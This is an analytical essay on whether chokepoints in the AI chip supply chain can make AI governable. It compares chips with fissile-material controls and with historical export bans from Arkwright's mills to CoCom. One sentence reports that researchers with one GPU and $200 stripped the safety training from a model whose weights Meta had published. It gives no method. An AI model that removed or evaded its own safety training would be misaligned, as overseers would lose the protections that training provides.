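# Whether AI chip chokepoints can compensate for unfavorable conditions for governing AI

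## The claim that scarce chips can make AI governable

AI governance means setting and enforcing rules on who builds artificial intelligence, how they build it and what they may do with it. Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute, which is the amount of calculation that specialized chips perform to train the model and later run it. Anyone who obtains data or algorithms can copy them, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Some researchers and policymakers therefore conclude that governments can control AI through chips in ways they can't through software.

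Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) make a mild version, arguing that compute deserves attention because governing it is feasible, although some things are better left ungoverned. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee for the AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes the concentrated chip supply chain as a "governance asset" that governments should preserve in case they one day want to restrain AI development altogether. Each version depends on a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that only a few firms or states can perform and can therefore deny to everyone else.

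### Three conditions that count against governing AI

AI software can be copied freely, AI has high military value, and states agree on little about it. Governments have faced all of these difficulties before. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

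The history of encryption is a warning about trying to control technology that is easy to copy. Until the 1970s, the US government had a near-monopoly on cryptography. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency tried to contain it, but failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. For two decades, the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Motivated users abroad got strong encryption anyway, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost market share to foreign competitors. The weakened versions that firms built for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. The government dropped most of the controls within a few years of a critical National Academies report in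 1996.

AI models are just as easy to copy. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it once it is trained. No one yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted.

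Military value gives states a reason to refuse limits on themselves. After 1945 the United States tried to remain the sole owner of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and barred exchanges with other countries even on industrial uses, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949. The early developers of the Internet, by contrast, saw little in it that threatened national security, so the US government could fund the research, privatize the main network in 1995 and leave the standards to engineers. AI is closer to the nuclear case, though commercial uses have driven its development so far. Military value can also help governance. Vermeer thinks that even adversaries might accept common rules if they agree on avoiding certain dangers, and only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15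 to 25 that President Kennedy predicted by the 1970s.

The history of genetic engineering shows how much governance can depend on agreement about risks. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on the restrictions under which work could resume. The community was small and the questions were mostly technical. Four decades later, the editing of human embryos raised ethical questions for many more people, with more money at stake, and no such consensus formed. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of his country's regulations. Vermeer finds no comparable agreement about the risks of AI, and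 notes that many signatories of a 2023 call to pause AI research promptly ignored it.

Encryption is the only one of these four technologies that Vermeer lists as having no controllable physical asset, and export controls on it failed. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and governance of embryo editing broke down even though there is plenty of physical material to inspect. A physical control point therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. Accordingly, Vermeer thinks the nuclear model fits AI only if AI poses serious risks, takes large resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Chips are the obvious candidate for such an asset.

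### How an AI chip comes to exist

An accelerator is a chip designed to train and run AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centers. Its production depends first on lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In leading-edge fabrication, the most advanced process in commercial production, a chip factory uses these machines to build up the processor's circuits layer by layer.

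Nvidia designs the accelerator, and a contract manufacturer makes its processor. Separately, memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which the processor would run far below its potential. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a working accelerator. Data-center operators wire thousands of accelerators together, and most AI developers rent them remotely.

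Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated these steps are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Step | Who dominates | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
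| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% for Taiwan as a whole | no figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | 86% | no figure |
| Cloud data centers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 63% together | 1,410 |

The market for the models themselves is less concentrated than any of these, with a score of about 1,150 by usage on one popular platform. A government that wants to deal with few companies therefore has to work upstream. Akimitsu also explains why, at some of these chokepoints, refusing to supply an input matters more than raising its price. If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds about 1 percent to that cost, but without the input the product can't be made. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that chips need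 in tiny amounts. China produces about 99 percent of it, so the United States and its allies do not control every chokepoint.

### Why researchers single out compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, attribute four properties to compute.

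Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses that much power needs permits and an industrial electricity supply. Compute is also excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. Two users cannot use the same capacity at once, whereas a published algorithm is open to everyone at the same time. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, while nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, compute comes from a concentrated supply chain that newcomers cannot quickly duplicate, and this concentration strengthens the other three properties.

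These properties are weaker in practice than in theory. An operator could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not show whether a data center is training an AI model or hosting websites. Excludability weakens after a chip is sold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), US export controls (rules that require a government license to sell certain goods abroad) assume that officials can check how a buyer uses a chip, notice when it is passed on through a third country, and stop a barred customer from renting the same capacity elsewhere. The controls do not themselves give officials any of these abilities.

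Sastry and colleagues acknowledged serious limits to governing AI through chips. Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep reducing the cost of reaching a given capability. Some specialized models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Researchers with one GPU and $200 undid the safety training of a model whose weights Meta had published. Buyers cut off from chips have a strong incentive to smuggle them or build their own supply chain. The power to monitor and ration computing could also fall to people who would abuse it.

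The usefulness of chip controls depends largely on whether a government cares about who has the most capable models or about who can reach a fixed level of capability. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, only a few actors can build the best ones, and governments can influence those few by controlling their access to chips. But a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help with a biological weapon, gets cheaper to reach every year, and eventually chip policy can no longer contain it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governing compute may affect when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than whether it does.

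### What a chokepoint can give

The simplest use of a chokepoint is denial, which keeps a capability from someone. Delay only postpones the capability, and an announced denial becomes a delay once the buyer finds a substitute. Visibility means seeing who is building what. Akimitsu traces the pairing of denial and visibility to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who in 2019 described how states that host the central points of an economic network can shut adversaries out of it or gather information from what flows through it. For visibility into AI, Barnett considers it far easier to track new chips as they leave a few plants than to find those already sold.

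The remaining use is bargaining power. A government could offer chips to a country that accepts inspections or safety rules, or threaten to withhold them from one that does not.

These uses can conflict. A state that won't lift its chip ban in return for any concession can't use the ban to bargain, and buyers who turn to smugglers no longer appear in the records used to trace chips. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) also describes a security dilemma in which each state collects chokepoints to protect itself, which alarms other states into doing the same. American pressure already keeps ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Congress is now considering a ban on the older generation of machines too, and China might retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals.

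### Restraining a rival and binding oneself

Export controls limit other countries' access to chips, but governing AI also requires the state that controls the chokepoint, and the companies within it, to accept limits, because a model can be dangerous no matter who trains it. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centers, so a policy that only keeps chips from China leaves most of the hardware ungoverned.

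Advocates of strict chip controls do connect them to governing AI. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers, including his own company Anthropic, must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His second essay, in November, proposed principles for legislation. As listed in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems build their own successors without human help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, explains how support for a speed limit leads to support for export controls. If AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the reasoning goes, the United States can risk observing one only if China slows down in parallel, and denying China chips would slow it down.

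But nothing obliges the leader to use its lead that way, and a wider lead could just as well encourage American companies to keep going. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of a halt, also doubts that one side's advantage is enough. States will probably accept prolonged restraint only if they can verify that their rivals comply, which means inspectors or monitoring devices in American data centers as well as Chinese ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption, rather than technical feasibility, as the main obstacle to such devices, since it is unclear why the leading AI nations would put them in their own chips. The START treaties offer some precedent, since Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But they did so as near equals, whereas a chokepoint is useful to its holder because the two sides are unequal.

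### How to judge an offset

An offset is the degree to which control of chips makes up for a condition that makes AI harder to govern. Judging an offset means asking which condition chip control makes up for, how much and for how long. Chip control helps against free copying if a state that steals or downloads software still cannot train a leading model of its own. It helps against military value if losing access to chips would hurt a state more than accepting limits. It helps against weak agreement if a few suppliers and their governments can apply rules that the rest of the world has not consented to. Offsetting one condition may do nothing about another. For instance, once a developer releases a model's weights, control over training chips no longer keeps anyone from obtaining that model.

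Rhodium Group's scenarios show that the extent and duration of the US lead in compute need separate answers, because its near-term size depends largely on American enforcement and its duration largely on Chinese chip production. With strict enforcement against smuggling and remote rental, and no further licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips, the compute installed in the United States in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms can use, compared with 6 times otherwise. By 2030, the same policy would leave a gap of 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how fast China expands its own chip production. These multiples measure only how far the United States can hold back a rival. The case for governing AI through chips also requires evidence that the United States would restrain itself.

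## Fissile material as the model of a control point

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of governments slowing the spread of a militarily valuable technology by controlling one of its physical ingredients. That ingredient is fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. How far this precedent supports chip controls depends on how much controlling the material, rather than other factors, limited the spread.

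### Why the material is the hard part

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons that can split further nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to continue. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself. A bomb designer can lower the critical mass by compressing the material or surrounding it with a neutron reflector, but every design still needs a critical mass.

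Bomb material does not occur in nature. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in mass. They usually do this with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier molecules of a uranium gas toward the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so plants connect many of them in cascades. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms in a reactor from some of the uranium-238 in the fuel, and a reprocessing plant extracts it by dissolving the intensely radioactive spent fuel. A state that knows how to design a bomb therefore still needs either an enrichment plant or a reactor with a reprocessing plant.

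The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has set its inspectors a threshold called a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 10 tonnes for natural uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as critical masses or as the least that a weapon requires. They allow for manufacturing losses, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which the chronically underfunded agency could hardly afford. A bomb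 does physically require some minimum amount of material, but budgets and politics influence the threshold that inspectors use.

### Counting the material and restricting its trade

Inspectors can weigh fissile material, so they can audit it much as accountants audit cash. Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Plant operators report what they hold, and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements. The basic calculation is:

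material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Because of measurement error, the result is rarely exactly zero, and in a large plant the error can exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the discrepancy is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and visits at short notice. They also need to detect diversion quickly. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Worldwide, the IAEA made more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 locations in 2024.

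Most of this rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised to accept safeguards and not to acquire the weapons. States that have the weapons face much lighter inspection. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty voluntarily submit selected facilities to safeguards, while India, Israel and Pakistan have safeguards only on particular items.

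The other half of the system restricts trade. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, supplier states formed a committee in 1971 to draw up a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell to countries outside the treaty only under safeguards. Three years later India exploded a nuclear device, allegedly using American and Canadian items meant for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), the group now has 48 member governments, which agree on common rules for exporting nuclear goods and dual-use items.

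The group is in effect a cartel, and it included both sides of the Cold War. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes Soviet membership as a foregone conclusion from the start. In the *India NSG Exemption* (2008), the members waived their own rules to allow sales to safeguarded civilian plants in India, although India had never joined the NPT and had built a bomb.

### Where the controls failed

Pakistan got its enrichment technology from Europe. British, Dutch and German partners had founded Urenco in 1971 to sell enrichment services, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in the early 1970s. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. Pakistan then bought components from Western firms, often piece by piece and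 in forms that export lists did not yet cover. It had not joined the NPT, so it had no duty to let inspectors into its enrichment plant. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan later turned his purchasing network into a sales network, which supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. The official suppliers could refuse these customers but were no longer the only source. Even so, buying the equipment was not enough for Libya, which gave up its program in 2003 without having enriched a meaningful amount of uranium.

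North Korea joined the NPT and cheated by secretly extracting plutonium, which the IAEA discovered in the 1990s. The country left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. In September 2026, Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reported that a new building at the country's main nuclear complex could hold up to 28 centrifuge cascades. By November the country had also extended its original enrichment plant there, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The IAEA based its September findings on satellite images and open sources, including photographs in North Korean state media. Outsiders can still observe construction this way, but they cannot measure how much material the plants produce.

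Accounting works only while the state being audited cooperates. In Iran, inspectors lost track of material that they had already counted. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, 2026). That is about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not disclosed what happened to the stock. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). By November 2026, inspectors had lacked reliable knowledge of the stock for a year and a half, when the goal is to go no longer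 than one month (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

### Why most states never built a bomb

Pakistan and North Korea are exceptions, but the controls may not be why most states have no bomb. Carl Robichaud argues in *Asterisk* magazine that there are only nine nuclear-armed states because nearly all the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s expected more nuclear-armed states because they assumed that any state able to build a bomb would do so. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. About two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb but do not build one.

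The history of the centrifuge supports this view. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that technical progress has put basic enrichment within reach of even developing countries. In a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp writes that early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fit in a high-school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator and made enough material for one bomb a year. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

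Kemp's team studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (Nextgov, 2014) reported the study's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Some of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp identifies only Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose institutions seem to have been too weak to run a centrifuge program.

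Kemp therefore wants governments to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, observes that American nuclear experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether supply or demand matters more, and that one article was unlikely to settle the matter. The two are also hard to separate, because a government that decides a bomb isn't worth the trouble is partly responding to export controls, inspections and sanctions. Kemp's evidence shows that many states could have built enrichment plants, but not how many would have gone further if doing so had been cheap, quick and secret.

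Control of the material still explains four effects. It added years and expense to weapons programs, which gave other states time to respond. It allowed governments that had given up the bomb to prove it to their neighbors, who then had less reason to build their own. It also gave suppliers something to trade. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point to American arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which agree not to enrich uranium in return for reactor fuel. Finally, it was probably most effective against non-state groups, which have no mines or reactors of their own. Sastry and colleagues report no case of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years and give the control regime some of the credit.

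Control of fissile material therefore offset the high military value of nuclear weapons effectively when a state's demand for them was moderate, but only weakly when demand was strong. It helped discourage hesitant states, but Pakistan and North Korea still got their bombs. It also didn't restrain the states that already had the material. By Robichaud's count, the United States and the Soviet Union together had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

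Chip controls would have to achieve more on their own than controls on fissile material have. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons at little economic cost, and allies offered some of them protection in return. Few governments would willingly go without advanced AI, which could bring economic growth as well as military power. The taboo against nuclear weapons also grew out of the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and there has been no comparable event involving AI.

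### Uranium and chips compared

Sastry and colleagues, who offer the most detailed defense of the comparison, liken chip production to uranium mining and model training to enrichment. They admit that the analogy is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data center is like an enrichment plant. The trained model is the product, as enriched uranium is.

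| Property | Fissile material | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum quantity | Kilograms, with a floor set by physics | No fixed floor; the number needed for a given capability keeps falling | Fissile material |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity, from fuel below bomb grade | Business, science and military work on the same chips | Fissile material |
| Detectability | Radioactive, but an enrichment plant can be small | Not radioactive, but large clusters need a great deal of power | Depends on the stage |
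| Wear | Usable for many decades | Chips fail or become outdated within years | Chips |
| Substitutes | Very few | Older chips, rented chips and better algorithms | Fissile material |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled dual-use item | A single company at some steps | Chips |

The lack of a minimum quantity for chips is a serious problem for rule-writers. The IAEA has used the same "significant quantities" of nuclear material since 1980, but a comparable threshold for chips would need constant revision as training requires fewer chips. However, chip inspectors could tolerate small losses, because a smuggler has to move thousands of chips to make a difference to frontier AI development, whereas 25 kilograms of stolen uranium-235 may be enough for a bomb.

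Civilian use makes monitoring chips more intrusive than monitoring fissile material. Klyman and Piliero somewhat overstate the case when they argue that nuclear programs have a hard line between peaceful and military activity because a power reactor needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and Robichaud notes that the NPT lets a state come very close to a weapon while obeying the rules. But inspectors can at least measure how enriched the uranium is, and they never have to ask what people do with the electricity. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent on the same hardware.

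Chips are harder to catch in transit than uranium but potentially easier to find in use. Customs officers can detect radiation from nuclear material at a port, and much of the IAEA's work relies on matching that radiation to a precise composition. A crate of accelerators gives off no such signal. But thousands of them running together use far more power than Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant, which could run on a diesel generator.

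Chips lose their usefulness faster than fissile material, which helps whoever controls the supply. Iran's uranium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but a country cut off from new accelerators is left with chips that wear out and fall behind newer ones. Chip production is also concentrated among fewer suppliers than nuclear production ever was, which makes it easier to control. But the political position is weaker. The nuclear cartel included America's main rival at the time, while today's chip controls mainly target China, which gives China a strong reason to build an alternative supply.

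The comparison with fissile material is weakest after a model has been trained. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, so a leaked design does limited damage to nuclear controls. But a leaked or published model is a finished product, and hardware controls cannot recall it. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a reason to secure model weights strongly and to put controls in place before dangerous models are widely available.

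### The case against the nuclear framework

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn reject the whole approach. Their first argument is that AI has far more general uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI is useful nearly everywhere and isn't itself a weapon, so a regime designed to keep it from spreading would block mostly harmless uses. Sastry and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to control only specialized AI chips and leave ordinary computers alone. But they accept that more and more risky capabilities will then become achievable on hardware that nobody governs.

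Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that its owners can keep from others. An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain. They think compute comes closest, but smugglers get chips into China, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. These points about chips are strong, but the contrast with uranium is less convincing, because natural uranium is fairly common and the controls depended on the difficulty of processing it. If Kemp is right, that barrier had largely gone by the 1980s. Nuclear controls were still worth having, even though they were also leaky and temporary.

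Chips may even be a better control point than fissile material in one respect. Nextgov quotes Kemp's explanation that the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same while the skills of states kept growing. The best AI chips improve every year, so anyone trying to catch up has to match a standard that keeps rising. That helps a government that wants to stay ahead, but not one that wants to contain a fixed level of capability.

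The last objection is that AI's strategic value grows by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, since many states have settled for being able to build a bomb without building one. AI's gradual value makes partial denial worthwhile, because a rival with half the chips is worse off than one with all of them, but it also leaves no obvious line that states could agree not to cross. And if models slightly behind the best are good enough for most military purposes, as Horowitz and Kahn suspect, then withholding the best chips puts little pressure on a determined government.

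The two camps are closer on practical effects than their language suggests. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls can delay competitors, and Sastry and colleagues expect compute controls mainly to affect timing. They differ over which institutions to build. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, and consider working toward an "IAEA for AI" a distraction.

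*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups, covering the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that much of the analogy's use does not depend on the two technologies being alike. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Several of the works discuss controlling chips as a counterpart to fissile material, partly because of doubts that anyone can verify limits on software. One of them, a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, concluded that verification might become manageable if it focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

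The review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether chip controls would succeed. Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so the sample favors people who find the comparison helpful. Several of those works are still pessimistic about agreement between rivals. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

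## How long earlier technological monopolies lasted

Chip controls are meant to preserve a lead the United States and its allies still hold. Governments have tried to do the same with spinning machines, the atomic bomb and computers. Rivals obtained the spinning machines within 20 years and the bomb within about four, while the lead in computers lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Britain's ban on exporting machines

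Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. His machines spun strong yarn continuously and needed little skill to tend, which gave Britain a large cost advantage that Parliament wanted to protect. An act of 1719 already punished anyone who recruited British craftsmen to work abroad, and craftsmen who ignored an official warning to come home could lose the right to inherit property. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen cloth. In 1781 it extended the ban to machines, models and drawings.

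By 1784 the German merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had Arkwright's type of machine running near Düsseldorf, in a mill he named Cromford. The American merchant Moses Brown bought locally made copies but couldn't get them to work. Samuel Slater could, because he had served an apprenticeship with one of Arkwright's former partners. Slater sailed for New York in 1789 without any drawings, and by the end of 1790 he had rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island from memory. Power looms crossed the Atlantic in much the same way, as memorized knowledge that customs officers couldn't find by opening crates. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills from 1810 to 1812, memorized what he could and had a working loom by 1814.

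The bans also created competitors. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's firm became one of the largest machine builders in Europe. British machine makers complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, but many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate from 1824, licensed some machinery exports from 1825 and repealed the remaining restrictions in 1843.

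Britain's lead in the cotton industry outlasted the bans meant to protect it. Around 1850, Britain still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles, thanks to experienced workers, cheap coal and an enormous export trade. Foreigners needed 13 to 19 years to get Arkwright's machines running, but far longer to match Britain's cotton industry as a whole. The bans probably contributed little to that longer lead.

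### Four years of atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American officials had expected a longer monopoly, partly because they had tried to buy up the world's uranium ore. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to acquire it. The chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project. The best source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where some ore was 65 percent uranium oxide, while most mines elsewhere worked ore with less than 1 percent. By the end of the war the Trust had secured nearly all the rich ore then known in the West.

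Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, because he believed it had little usable ore and its industry was too backward. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who oversaw the project for the government, were much closer when they warned the Secretary of War in 1944 that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts who did not yet know about it still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

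The Trust's ore program made a bomb more expensive for Stalin, but it failed because he was willing to pay and uranium can be extracted from poor ore. In 1945 Soviet search teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, which helped fuel the first Soviet reactor. The Soviet government then took control of mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, sent in tens of thousands of workers, many of them conscripts, and dug poor ore in Central Asia that few commercial companies would have mined.

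Spying saved the Soviet Union more time. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis written at the US Air Force's Air University, Brow (2017) estimates that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow at least two years' advance notice of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one. Brow also points out that once a country uses a new weapon, every other government knows it is feasible, which removes much of the risk from trying to copy it. The United States also published a general account of its bomb project days after Hiroshima.

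The US nuclear monopoly lasted four years, which was not long enough to secure an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons. The main attempt was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected. A state that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept terms that would keep it permanently behind.

### The embargo on computers and chips

In 1949, the year of the first Soviet bomb test, the United States and its allies began a much longer attempt to keep a lead over the Soviet Union. They created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which lasted until 1994. Its members, eventually 17, included Japan and most of NATO. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, such as computers and advanced machine tools, but no treaty bound them to enforce the lists.

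The Soviet Union stayed years behind in microelectronics throughout this period, but observers disagree about how much credit CoCom deserves. Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that for practical purposes it worked, despite complaints about enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) are much more doubtful in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They conclude from CoCom that control lists keep growing, that the target obtains much of the technology anyway, and that controls set allies against one another.

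The lists grew partly because civilian and military technology overlap. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians were outraged to learn that the Soviet army was using trucks from a plant with Western equipment that officials had considered harmless. The Pentagon also came to care less about finished products than about the know-how to design and manufacture them, a much broader category. In the 1980s it insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists were harder to enforce, and other members saw less reason to respect them.

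The Soviet Union worked hard to get around the embargo. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers worldwide had the job of stealing technology, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley. They set up front companies and bribed customs officials. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Western governments also weakened the embargo through exceptions, which members could request and which ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. Under one exception, an American firm sold grinding machines for precision ball bearings that probably made Soviet missiles more accurate.

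#### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The most notorious breach came from companies inside the alliance. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. According to Galeev and Sastry, the exporters made little effort to hide the sale. Norwegian officials recorded the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japanese officials recorded the machines as an older model that CoCom did not cover. The suppliers also updated the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984.

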